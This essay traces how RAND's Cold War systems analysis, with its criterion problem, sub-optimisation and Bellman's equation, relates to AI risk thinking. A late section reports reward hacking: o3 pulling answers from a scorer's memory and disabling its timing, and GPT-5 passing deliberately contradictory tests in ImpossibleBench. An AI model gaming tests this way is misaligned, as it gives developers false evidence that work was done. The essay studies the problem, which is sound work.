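# How Cold War Systems Analysis Shaped Thinking about AI Risk

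## What was systems analysis, and where did it come from?

Systems analysis compares whole alternative future systems, such as two bomber fleets or two plans for defending a city, by their likely cost and effectiveness when much about the future is uncertain. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, developed it from the late 1940s to advise the US Air Force about nuclear war, a kind of war nobody had fought. RAND's staff and consultants also worked on game theory, scenarios, war games and a method of polling experts. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use versions of all of these. They model a race between AI companies, ask researchers when they expect machines to match humans, and write scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 account of how a few years of very fast AI progress might go.

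These tools look as if they came from RAND. Whether they did matters for more than historical reasons, because people who adopt a tool tend to adopt its assumptions, and RAND's analysts often assumed that each side in a contest thinks like a single person with consistent goals.

### Operations research in the Second World War

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use existing equipment and forces. The Royal Air Force's official history traces this work to British air defence between 1935 and 1939, when scientists were trying to work radar, a new and secret invention, into air force operations. Officers had no experience with such a device. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook by RAND staff, gives this as the main reason military commands took on scientists.

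The best-known case comes from the physicist Patrick Blackett, who ran operational research (the British name) for the Royal Navy. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) calls his report in favour of large convoys perhaps the most famous he wrote during the war. It rested on records showing that the number of ships submarines sank did not depend on the size of the convoy. To use invented figures, if submarines sink four ships from any convoy they find, ninety ships can lose twelve when sailing as three convoys but only four when sailing together. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the British typically began with a pattern like this and looked for a theory later, if at all, while American analysts began with a theory and went to the data for the numbers. In both countries, the best questions came from the civilians rather than the officers they served.

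The American side began in 1942, when Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), organised an anti-submarine research group for the US Navy. He later co-wrote the first American textbook on the subject, according to INFORMS's *Who Was Philip McCord Morse?*. After the war, a National Research Council committee set out to define the new field and quoted a British description of it as "quantitative common sense". The committee's members included Morse and Franklin Collbohm, the president of RAND.

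### Project RAND

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, did not want to lose the scientists when the war ended. In October 1945 he met Collbohm, then an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company, along with the head of Douglas and an MIT adviser, to plan a permanent research project. The project was called RAND, short for "research and development". INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates its start to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* gives 1946. Hounshell (1997) writes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that it was operating as a division of Douglas by March 1946.

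Managers at Douglas feared that housing the Air Force's advisers would hurt the company when it bid for Air Force contracts, and RAND's researchers disliked working for an aircraft maker. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which gave it $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained RAND's main customer until 1962. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* describes an agreement that let RAND start its own research and turn down requests it thought unsuitable.

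RAND hired more than two hundred professionals within two years, including mathematicians, engineers, physicists, chemists, economists and psychologists. According to Hounshell, missiles, electronics and aircraft together received 62 per cent of the research budget in the first half of 1949. Mathematics received 12 per cent, social science 11, nuclear physics 9 and economics 6. So RAND was still mostly an engineering organization, and the economists, who would do more than anyone to spread systems analysis, had the smallest share.

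In December 1946 a small group met to decide how RAND should study "military worth", meaning how much a weapon or a plan contributes to winning. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton statistician, wanted to stay close to things that could be measured, such as the number of weapons and their effects on targets. He warned that results would become less reliable the further the analysts moved from hard data. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician who had trained as a philosopher, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty that took account of human behaviour and circumstances. The group settled nearer to Helmer's position, which mattered a great deal for what followed. Wilks was surely right about reliability, but if RAND had followed his advice, it could have said little about nuclear war, because there was almost no hard data on it.

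### A war without data

The new studies differed from operations research in three ways, all of which made them harder.

The first studies after the war compared weapons that did not exist yet. A convoy analyst in 1942 could count ships, but an analyst choosing a bomber for development had to guess what the world would look like when the bomber arrived. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958), the strategist who led RAND's study of overseas air bases, used the B-36 bomber to show how wrong such guesses could turn out to be. Air Force planners conceived it in April 1941 in case Britain fell, with a range of 10,000 miles so that it could bomb Germany from far away. By the summer of 1943 Britain was safe, no prototype had arrived, and the planners wanted the B-36 in case the island campaign against Japan failed. That campaign succeeded, and after Hiroshima the B-36, designed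 to carry high explosive, looked like a way to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union.

The enemy would also adapt. German submarine crews had adapted, but British analysts could see the effect in the next month's sinkings. An analyst planning ten years ahead had to imagine the Soviet response to an American weapon that the Soviets had not yet seen. Wohlstetter thought most studies did this poorly. Some fixed the enemy's intentions and capabilities in advance, and others placed no constraints on the enemy.

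Quade and Boucher listed the "absence of ways to test its validity" among the things that separate military systems analysis from ordinary engineering. They still saw a need for analysis, because experience of past wars no longer offered much guidance and without calculation there was no way to discover how many missiles it would take to destroy a set of targets.

Another difference is how clear the goals are. Quade and Boucher give the example of a man who has decided to buy a washing machine and can compare prices and capacities to find the best buy. A couple who have decided only to raise their standard of living must choose among a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and most of their difficulty is in working out what they want. Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist who headed systems analysis at the Pentagon, made the same point about war in a passage they quote. An analyst told to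 hunt submarines in a given area needs only one value judgement, that it is desirable to kill enemy submarines. National policy involves many such judgements, and Enthoven held that analysis could only trace what each policy would lead to, not prove that any of them was best.

### The steps of an analysis

Quade and Boucher name five elements that every analysis contains, and they insist that the result then be tested. Their example of protecting civilians from air attack, expanded slightly here, shows the order of these steps.

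1. The objective. The analyst finds out what the decision-maker wants, or ought to want, and how to measure success. Here it is to keep civilians alive.
2. The alternatives. Shelters count, and so do anti-aircraft defences, a strike on the enemy's own forces, and enough retaliatory power to discourage an attack. They need not resemble each other.
3. The costs. These are whatever the country gives up by choosing one alternative over another. Money covers most of them, though not all. In a campaign against guerrillas, Quade and Boucher count dead bystanders as a cost, since such deaths may recruit more guerrillas.
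4. The model. This is a simplified representation of the situation, with which the analyst estimates the costs and results of each alternative. It may be a set of equations, a computer program, a war game or a description in words.
5. The criterion. This is the measure of success by which the analysis ranks its alternatives, for instance the most lives saved for a fixed budget.
6. Sensitivity tests. The analyst changes an assumption, say by doubling the number of attacking bombers, and sees whether the ranking changes.

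The analyst then repeats the process with better alternatives or a better model until, in the textbook's words, "time or money force a cutoff". In the early years, RAND's analysts hoped to compute the one best system. By 1968, they were looking at least as often for systems that would do tolerably well across many futures, including ones the planners had badly misjudged.

A criterion has to cope with chance. The standard way is to use expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a new radar would probably work very well but might fail disastrously, while the old one is certain to do a modest job. With made-up values:

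- New radar: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −500) = 90 − 50 = 40
- Old radar: 1.0 × 30 = 30

Anyone who maximises expected utility buys the new radar. But if its chance of failure rises from 10 to 12 per cent, its score drops to 28 and the old radar scores higher. Sensitivity tests are meant to reveal when a decision depends on such a small change, here two percentage points, which no analyst could measure for a machine that hasn't been built.

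The formula also needs somebody whose values go into it. In the summer of 1948, Helmer told the young economist Kenneth Arrow that game theorists at RAND wanted to treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players, and asked in what sense countries have utilities, since they are not people. Arrow thought the question was easy and agreed to write up the answer. It became *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), in which Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can always combine many people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. RAND's analysts had thus raised the problem of treating a country as a single rational actor before most of their famous studies appeared.

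### Three companion tools

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. RAND became its leading centre after the war, though Charles Hitch, who ran the economics department, later called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes.

A scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events that analysts use to explore how a situation could develop. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who wrote about surviving nuclear war, often gets credit for making scenarios a planning tool.

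The Delphi method is a way of polling experts anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers share a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own.

### The Whiz Kids

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company in 1961 to become President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense. He had worked in the Army Air Forces' statistical office during the war and shared RAND's preference for quantitative analysis. The analysts he gathered at the Pentagon, many of them from RAND, were nicknamed the "Whiz Kids", as McNamara's own circle at Ford had been. Hitch came as Comptroller and brought a budgeting system that RAND had designed for the Air Force, which, Hounshell notes, had rejected it.

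Under the old procedure, each service worked out what it needed, and budget officials cut the total using little more than intuition. Hitch's system set out planned spending several years ahead, grouped it by objective, and required systems analyses of the alternatives. In 1965, President Johnson ordered every federal department to adopt it.

Members of Congress objected to the change. Representative Mendel Rivers complained that, by the logic of cost-effectiveness, the army should go back to bows and arrows because they cost less than rifles. But the method weighs effectiveness as well as cost. Senator John Pastore made the better objection that the enemy might not use the same criteria. Quade and Boucher reply to the critics that the faults lie in incompetent work, or in readers who ignore the limits of the results. This does not fully answer Pastore's objection, which would apply to competent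 work as well.

### "Cold War rationality"

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historians Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four colleagues call this style of thought Cold War rationality. They mean the postwar ideal of reasoning by formal rules, preferably ones that a computer could follow, with as little personal judgement as possible. They describe a "loose conglomerate" of fields that included systems analysis, operations research, game theory and nuclear strategy. They place its heyday in the United States between 1945 and the early 1980s, and attribute it to lavish funding, new institutions such as RAND, and fear of a catastrophic war.

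The label fits RAND's first years well, when its mathematicians spoke of a complete science of warfare, but it fits the 1968 textbook less well. In that book, Quade and Boucher say that analysts soon found defence planning too complicated for a purely quantitative approach, and that the purpose of a model is to help experts apply their judgement. Critics of RAND's methods have sometimes attacked a position that its analysts had already given up.

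### AI risk, and three kinds of historical link

People who worry about AI risk argue that developers may soon build AI systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. They argue that a very capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction and end up controlling what humans now control, and that competition between companies and between countries leaves developers little time to prevent this. The most extreme danger they describe is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sceptics dispute each of these claims. Both groups are somewhat like RAND's analysts in 1950, because they are arguing about an event that has never happened and that they cannot run as an experiment.

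That likeness can lead people to overstate RAND's influence. A claim of influence can mean three different things. A documented borrowing is recorded use of earlier work, as when Hitch took RAND's budgeting system to the Pentagon. A common ancestor is a source that two things share, though neither came from the other. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed some of the first AI programs at RAND in the 1950s, alongside the game theorists and the bomber analysts, so AI research and nuclear strategy share some ancestry even where neither field learned from the other. A resemblance is a similarity with no demonstrated contact. Quade and Boucher mention a Colonel Leonard Ayres, whose statistical branch at the US War Department did similar analysis in the First World War, but they name nobody in the Second World War who learned from it. Resemblances are the easiest links to find but prove the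 least, since two groups facing an unprecedented disaster may well arrive at the same methods independently.

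## What happened when an analysis measured the wrong thing?

An analysis ranks its alternatives by a criterion, and a bad criterion produces a bad ranking even when the data are accurate and the arithmetic is careful. RAND learned this early. Its first large study of bombing, which the mathematician Edwin Paxson finished in 1950, recommended an aircraft that the Air Force refused to buy. Its study of air bases, which Albert Wohlstetter's team finished in 1954, became Air Force policy. Much of the difference came from what each team chose to measure. RAND's economists called this choice the criterion problem, and AI developers face a very similar problem when their systems learn to score well on a task without doing it.

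### Paxson's bomber

RAND began the bombing study in 1946 with two purposes that were in tension. The Air Force wanted to know which bombers and atomic bombs to buy. Some of RAND's mathematicians hoped the study would start their complete science of warfare. Paxson, who took charge in 1947, shared their ambition.

The work soon became unwieldy. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, reports that just finding the best aircraft took well over a hundred equations. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade, who later co-edited RAND's 1968 textbook, also used game theory to model duels between bombers and fighters. Their model gave a fighter in a certain position a 60 per cent chance of shooting the bomber down, but fighters in that position had succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the Second World War.

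In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND how wide its next atomic bomb should be, and Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president, used the request to make the team finish something. Paxson narrowed the problem. Given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum of money to buy and run a bomber force for four years, which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike? The report of March 1950 still covered about 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. It ranked the bombers by three ratios:

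- damage for a fixed cost, whatever the losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

Turboprops, whose gas turbines drive propellers, scored better on the ratios than the faster and more expensive jets. The best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds at take-off when judged by cost or by pounds of aircraft lost, and about 170,000 pounds when judged by aircrews lost.

The study's cost ratio ignored the lives of aircrews, but another ratio counted them, and counting them made the best bomber more than 50 percent heavier. The study is often retold as one that gave no value to aircrews' lives, which is too simple. It had no way to weigh a crew against a dollar. Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean later wrote that there was no generally acceptable way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed.

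The Air Force had practical reasons to say no. It had settled on an all-jet design for the B-52 in October 1948 and ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers the next month. General George Kenney, who ran the Air University, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in dismay at the "budget" bombers and had his staff critique the study. They found that the study favoured turboprops only when budgets were small, and that jets would be more efficient with more money. They also noted that Paxson had modelled a single strike, so his analysis gave no value to bombers that returned and could fly again. The staff expected a study of several strikes to favour the jet.

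Watts thinks the Air Force was right, and notes that B-52s are still flying. But the Air Force was partly lucky about the budget. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defence in the fiscal year 1950, and some senior officers sympathised with a study that took such limits seriously. North Korea invaded the South three months after the report came out, and the next year's defence budget passed $47 billion. Without that war, the cheap turboprop might have looked sensible. The study's assumption of a single strike is harder to excuse, because it was about how to fight, and it meant from the start that durable aircraft had no extra value. The study also considered only an all-out attack on Soviet industry, leaving out other uses of the bombers, such as a limited strike to halt an invasion of Europe or an attack on the Soviet nuclear force.

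James Lipp's group at RAND had taken more care over the question in an earlier study. In 1948 it considered how to defend the United States against atomic attack. One bomb could destroy a city, so a defence that stopped nine bombers in ten would still allow a catastrophe, even though the share of bombers shot down was a natural criterion. The group declined to recommend any defensive system and suggested that the government would buy more safety by spending the money on intelligence.

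In January 1951, six RAND economists and analysts, including Hitch, wrote a paper called *What Is the Best System?*, which explained why ratios like Paxson's mislead. Returns diminish, so doubling one input rarely doubles the output. And a plan that gets the most out of one scarce resource, such as aircraft weight, will usually waste others. McKean later gave the example of one bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The smaller system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the larger one only 4, but the smaller one might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". This objection hardly applies to Paxson's cost ratio, because Paxson had fixed the budget, but it does apply to the other two. Measured per crew lost, a force that destroys one target and loses one crew scores the same as a force that destroys a hundred targets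 and loses a hundred crews.

The Air Force turned down Paxson's aircraft but kept the method. It was fighting the Navy over money and missions, and many officers saw that an apparently scientific analysis would help.

### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases for Strategic Air Command, the force that would carry out a nuclear attack. Congress had just authorised $1.5 billion for such bases. Wohlstetter, a consultant at the time, nearly declined the request because it looked so tedious. He then realised that the Soviet Union would soon have enough atomic bombs to attack the bases, and that this threat mattered far more than terrain or climate.

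At the time, the Air Force planned to keep most bombers in the United States during peacetime and fly them to bases near the Soviet Union when war began. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways to base the force the Air Force expected to have between 1956 and 1961, which included about 1,600 B-47s and their reconnaissance versions. In wartime, the bombers could operate from advanced bases close to the enemy, from intermediate bases further back, from the United States with aerial refuelling, or from the United States with brief fuel stops at overseas bases.

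| Base system | Cost | Exposure to Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | More than 50% extra on the peacetime cost of a wing | Very high, with too little warning for bombers to leave |
| Intermediate overseas bases | High, because of the longer flights as well as the overseas bases | Little or no better than at advanced bases |
| US bases, fuel from tankers | 320% of the cost of the same campaign with ground refuelling | Losses of 75–85% without warning, under 20% with it |
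| US bases, fuel stops overseas | About 15% extra on the three-year cost of a wing for a refuelling base | As above at home, with a small share of the force at risk overseas for a few hours |

An unrefuelled B-47 could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away. Compared with flying unrefuelled, it cost three times as much to reach 3,600 miles with tankers and ten times as much to reach 5,200 miles, because each extra tanker added less range than the one before.

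Wohlstetter and colleagues brought in one consideration at a time, so a reader can see the answer change. If only the distance to the target matters, the bombers should be as close to it as possible. Soviet fighters are another reason to use bases abroad, since bombers that can approach from several sides force the defenders to spread out. The cost of supplying distant bases is a reason against them, but a small one. They then considered Soviet attacks on the bases. If bombers can easily reach the Soviet Union from a base, Soviet bombers can easily reach that base too. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning, and a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the aircraft there.

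The ranking then depended on how many bombs the Soviet Union would use. Against 30 bombs and 200 bombers, advanced bases with improved defences came second to ground refuelling from the United States. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, a campaign from the advanced bases cost as much as one that relied on tankers. The intermediate bases did worst, because they required long flights and still left aircraft exposed. Ground refuelling hardly suffered, because the bombers would rarely be at the overseas bases when a bomb fell. Nobody in 1954 knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, which was a good reason to prefer the plan that depended least on that number.

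The team also tested ways to protect the overseas bases, with more radar, more fighters and shelters against blast. These measures raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived an attack by 35 per cent, so the share of bombers that survived must have doubled (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2). Judged only by the cost of each bomber bought, the protection would have looked like a waste of money.

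Watts says the new criterion was whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back, and cites a 2016 telephone conversation with Andrew Marshall, a RAND economist who had known the project. The report's own summary supports a milder version. It still compares the systems by the cost of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets, much as Paxson might have done, but it adds the cost of defending the bases and of the bombers lost on the ground. When the team instead fixed the budget and counted the targets destroyed, the systems ranked in the same order and the gaps between them grew.

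The Air Force adopted the main recommendation after about 92 briefings. Quade later credited the study with saving a billion dollars in construction, although according to its summary the Air Force was already moving towards the recommended system. The study wrongly predicted that the bomber's range would stay critical and that missiles were unlikely to change that within ten years. The first American intercontinental missiles went on alert in 1959. Still, the study gave much better advice than Paxson's, using far simpler mathematics.

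### Sub-optimisation

Hitch gave the general argument in a 1953 article, *Sub-optimization in Operations Problems*. No analyst can compare everything a government might do with all its resources, so a large organisation gives each department a budget and a narrow task. The department then does the best it can by its own measure. This is sub-optimisation, and it may not serve the higher goal. Hitch complained that analysts usually took the first plausible measure they thought of. If they could not learn to choose better ones, he thought, their methods might prove "worse than useless" to government and industry.

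In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a lecture based on Hitch's article, McKean (1953) compares the careless analyst to a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. He notes that a whole firm's profits can fall when its sales department maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, or when a foreman minimises the number of rejected parts. He also gives the example of a government office that judges itself by the number of letters each typist produces.

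McKean did not think more effort would solve the problem. An analyst can examine only a few alternatives and a few guesses about outside events, and must then judge the results by a stand-in for what the client wants. Even "maximise profits" leaves open whether a manager should prefer money now or later, and how much risk to take for it. A department also tends to overlook the costs it imposes on other departments, much as a factory ignores the laundry bills of people living downwind of its smoke.

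One remedy is to change the prices that a department faces. McKean describes a Navy scheme that sold supplies to military units instead of handing them out free. Soldiers who buy uniforms from an allowance will take better care of them, as the Defense Department wants. But if they also have to buy rifles and hand grenades from that allowance, they may buy fewer than the department wants them to have.

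*Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956) criticizes the practice of judging a convoy's escort screen by the probability that it will keep enemy submarines out. The surest way to score well on this criterion is to leave every ship in harbour. If a rule forbids that, the next best answer is to pack the escorts around a few convoys, which leaves too few escorts to move enough cargo across the Atlantic. The analyst can add more rules, but Hitch takes the need for repeated constraints as a sign that the criterion is wrong. The purpose of the escorts is to get cargo across the ocean, and a good criterion has to reflect that.

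Suppose a procurement office must spend a fixed budget on bombers and judges each plan by how many it buys. The country needs bombers that will survive an enemy attack, so the office may choose the wrong plan.

| Plan | Bombers bought | Share that survives | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bases without protection | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Forward bases with protection | 800 | 45% | 360 |
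| Home bases with fuel stops abroad | 700 | 80% | 560 |

The office picks the first plan because it scores best on the office's measure, even though it is the worst by the country's. Suppose somebody then finds another plan, which saves on construction by putting the whole force on one forward base. This plan provides 1,200 bombers, of which 5 per cent survive. The office's score rises by a fifth, while the number of surviving bombers falls from 200 to 60.

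So a more thorough search can make the outcome worse. The plan with the most bombers may well be adequate if it is chosen from a handful of similar plans. But a set of 400,000 plans is much more likely to include one that scores highly because the criterion leaves something out, and a search for the highest score will tend to find it.

### Warnings from inside RAND

Hitch criticized other analysts for avoiding the question of which criterion to use. Some let the client choose it, though no scientist would let a client choose the equations. Others ran every measure they could think of through the computer and took a kind of majority vote. Hitch suspected they avoided the question because it involved value judgements and did not feel like science. Hitch also thought that engineers used money as a measure too rarely, choosing tons of steel or hours of waiting when dollars would have better measured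 what a plan used up.

The economist Armen Alchian, another of the six behind the 1951 paper, went further in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (Alchian and Kessel, 1954), which warned that such analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft and related systems unless people used them in a different environment from the prevailing one. This was one of the sharpest criticisms of the method, and it was written at RAND in the same year as the air-base report, the method's best success.

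Herman Kahn and the mathematician Irwin Mann wrote in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957) that almost any honest and competent person could produce useful results in wartime operations research, but that such people often did badly in systems analysis.

Kahn and Mann's companion text, *Ten Common Pitfalls*, began as what they called a "diatribe" against common practices, which they softened and stripped of personal examples. One pitfall is modelism, where analysts become more interested in the model than in the world it represents. The duels that Paxson and Quade modelled seem to be an example. Another is to treat statistical uncertainty, such as the scatter of bombs around a target, with great care while neglecting the larger uncertainty about what sort of war it will be. A third is to forget that the enemy will react. Kahn and Mann credited Wohlstetter and Marshall as co-authors in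 a creative sense, which helps explain why the list resembles the lessons of the air-base study.

These warnings became standard teaching. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) held that the question matters more than the model, and that an analysis should produce new alternatives as well as eliminate old ones. Kahn and Wiener's *Ways To Go Wrong* begins its list with criteria that are too narrow, and blames organisations as much as analysts. Officials look after their own responsibilities, and a problem that crosses several offices may belong to nobody below the president. Kahn and Wiener add that people come to value a means as an end and keep pursuing it after conditions have changed. Later critics of quantification went further than these writers, who all thought better analysis was possible.

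### Bellman's equation

In the early 1950s, while the economists worried about what to maximise, the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for maximising a quantity over time when each decision affects the choices available later. It has three basic ingredients. The state is the situation at a given moment, an action is something the decision-maker can do in that state, and the reward is a number that measures the immediate gain.

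Bellman's insight was that a long series of decisions can be broken into one decision now and a shorter series afterwards. Whatever the first action is, the later ones should be the best possible from the state it leads to. In symbols:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)] ]

Here V(s), the value of state s, is the total reward that the best decisions will earn from there on. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The equation is recursive because V appears on both sides. When the number of decisions is fixed, one solves it by working backwards from the last.

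Paxson's single strike is an example, again with invented numbers. A hundred bombers can fly low or high. If they fly low, each destroys 0.5 of a target on average, and 60 per cent of the bombers are lost. If they fly high, each destroys 0.4 of a target on average, and 20 per cent are lost. With γ set to 1, later targets count in full.

- If there is only one strike, flying low destroys 50 targets and flying high destroys 40. Low is better.
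- If there are two strikes, the last one should still be low, so each surviving bomber is worth half a target.
- Flying low first destroys 50 targets and leaves 40 bombers, worth another 20. The total is 70.
- Flying high first destroys 40 targets and leaves 80 bombers, worth another 40. The total is 80.

The better first move changes once the survivors have a value, which is what Kenney's staff had said about the jet.

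The number of states grows so quickly as a problem gains variables that exact solutions soon become impractical. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, offers a way around it. In 1989 the computer scientist Christopher Watkins described Q-learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action from experience and corrects the estimate after each step, without needing a full model of the world. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, trace reinforcement learning to two main sources: the psychology of trial-and-error learning and the work on optimal control that includes Bellman's equation. Many of the methods that now train language models adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of solving the equation, but they still use its states,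 actions and rewards.

Reinforcement learning borrowed from Bellman, and the borrowing is documented. The criterion in a systems analysis and the reward in an AI system are related because both come from the mathematics of optimisation that flourished at RAND and elsewhere after the war. The mathematics doesn't check whether either one measures the right thing. Bellman's equation takes the reward, R, as given and finds the best actions for it, whether or not R measures anything worth having. Hitch and McKean's 1960 textbook on defence economics has a mathematical appendix on maximising, and Watts points out that its methods all assume somebody has already solved the criterion problem.

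### High scores and unfinished work

AI researchers use the term reward misspecification when the reward a developer writes down differs from what the developer wants. When a system exploits the difference, they call it reward hacking. In a June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 model for this behaviour. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1 per cent) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring program there. In one research task, which asked for a faster program, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

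Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built a cleaner test, *ImpossibleBench*. They took coding problems and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. A programmer who followed the instructions would fail every one, so any pass meant that the model had followed the tests instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version. When the researchers hid the tests, passes fell almost to zero.

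Both experiments measured scores on tests, not rewards during training. They show what the models did when getting a high score conflicted with following an instruction, but not how the models came to behave that way. The most likely explanation is that developers train models on many automatically scored coding tasks, and that shortcuts sometimes earned a reward.

The o3 case resembles Paxson's study but differs in two ways. First, Paxson's team apparently misunderstood the goal, believing that its ratios stood for military worth, whereas o3 could describe the goal correctly and still produce the shortcut. When METR asked o3 whether a strategy of this kind fitted what the user wanted, it said no in all ten trials. Second, generals who knew things that the ratios left out could read Paxson's report and reject it. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the system's behaviour directly,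 over far more attempts than anybody can read, and a developer may discover the fault only afterwards.

Hitch's advice about constraints applies fairly well to AI. A developer who finds a model tampering with a timer can penalise that, just as an analyst could forbid the convoy to stay in harbour. This may fix the immediate problem, but a developer who keeps adding such patches probably needs a different score. Better scores are hard to write, and hiding the tests also has a drawback, because programmers use tests to find their own mistakes.

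AI researchers seem to have found the criterion problem independently, rather than getting it from Hitch's work at RAND. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did much to put reward hacking on the field's agenda. It does not cite Hitch or McKean. It draws instead on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Norbert Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines, which alignment researchers do quote, is a more likely source than Hitch. Bomber analysts, economists and programmers have all run into the problem with little contact between them, so it is probably not peculiar to how RAND worked, which makes it look more serious.

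## How did ideas pass from nuclear planners to people worried about AI?

Some ideas passed directly, though fewer than the similarities between the two groups suggest. A few mathematicians who had worked on weapons or codes also wrote the earliest serious warnings about intelligent machines. Economists, statisticians and philosophers spread mathematics that RAND had used, often without mentioning RAND. In 2022, a researcher who had written about human extinction became RAND's president. But the people who made existential risk a field of study took their aims mostly from scientists who feared nuclear weapons and from people who hoped technology would transform humanity, and much less from the analysts who planned nuclear wars.

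### Von Neumann's crowded planet

John von Neumann helped plan American nuclear forces and also wrote about the dangers of technology. He co-founded game theory, worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, advised RAND, and led a committee that pressed the Air Force in 1954 to build intercontinental missiles quickly. By the time *Fortune* published his essay on those dangers in June 1955, President Eisenhower had appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

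Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that the earth had become too small for its technology. Because people can react only so fast, they had mostly used faster machines to act on a larger scale in the same time, through larger companies, armies and states. That was fairly safe while there was room to expand. By 1955 there was no room left, and even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure.

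Von Neumann thought nuclear energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate would all add to the strain. He noted that computers with 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or a week, and he expected them to take on industrial control and economic planning. He worried about what people would do with any powerful technology, including computers, but did not suggest that computers would acquire aims of their own or resist their operators.

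His forecasts were uneven. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be altering the climate by then. Fabius Maximus' annotated reprint, *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), points out that six decades later nobody could predict the effects of such interventions in the detail he expected.

Von Neumann did not think governments could escape the crisis by banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy lasts only perhaps five years. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so it would need worldwide enforcement by an authority that could exist only if countries had already settled their quarrels. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he was cautious about that too. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*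 reproduces a passage in which he describes the remaining option as a long series of "small, correct decisions".

States have since shown more restraint than he expected. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) cites estimates that up to 56 states may at some time have been able to start a nuclear weapons programme, and that only ten ever built weapons. No world government stopped the others. Still, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make, so nuclear weapons are easier to restrict than most technologies.

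People who worry about AI now read von Neumann's essay as an early work in their own field. *Can we survive technology? by John von Neumann*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, describes it as being about global catastrophic risks. That description is fair, but it came decades after the essay and doesn't show that people worried about AI learned from it.

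One of von Neumann's remarks did reach people worried about AI. After von Neumann's death, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann said technology was approaching a "singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this in a 1993 essay that did much to make "the Singularity" a name for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. The borrowing is documented, but Vinge used the word for a different idea, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress.

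### Wiener's war game

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, spent the Second World War trying to predict the paths of aircraft so that gunners could hit them. That work led him to cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After Hiroshima he turned against military research. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* printed his letter refusing to send a wartime paper to an engineer who wanted it for work on missiles.

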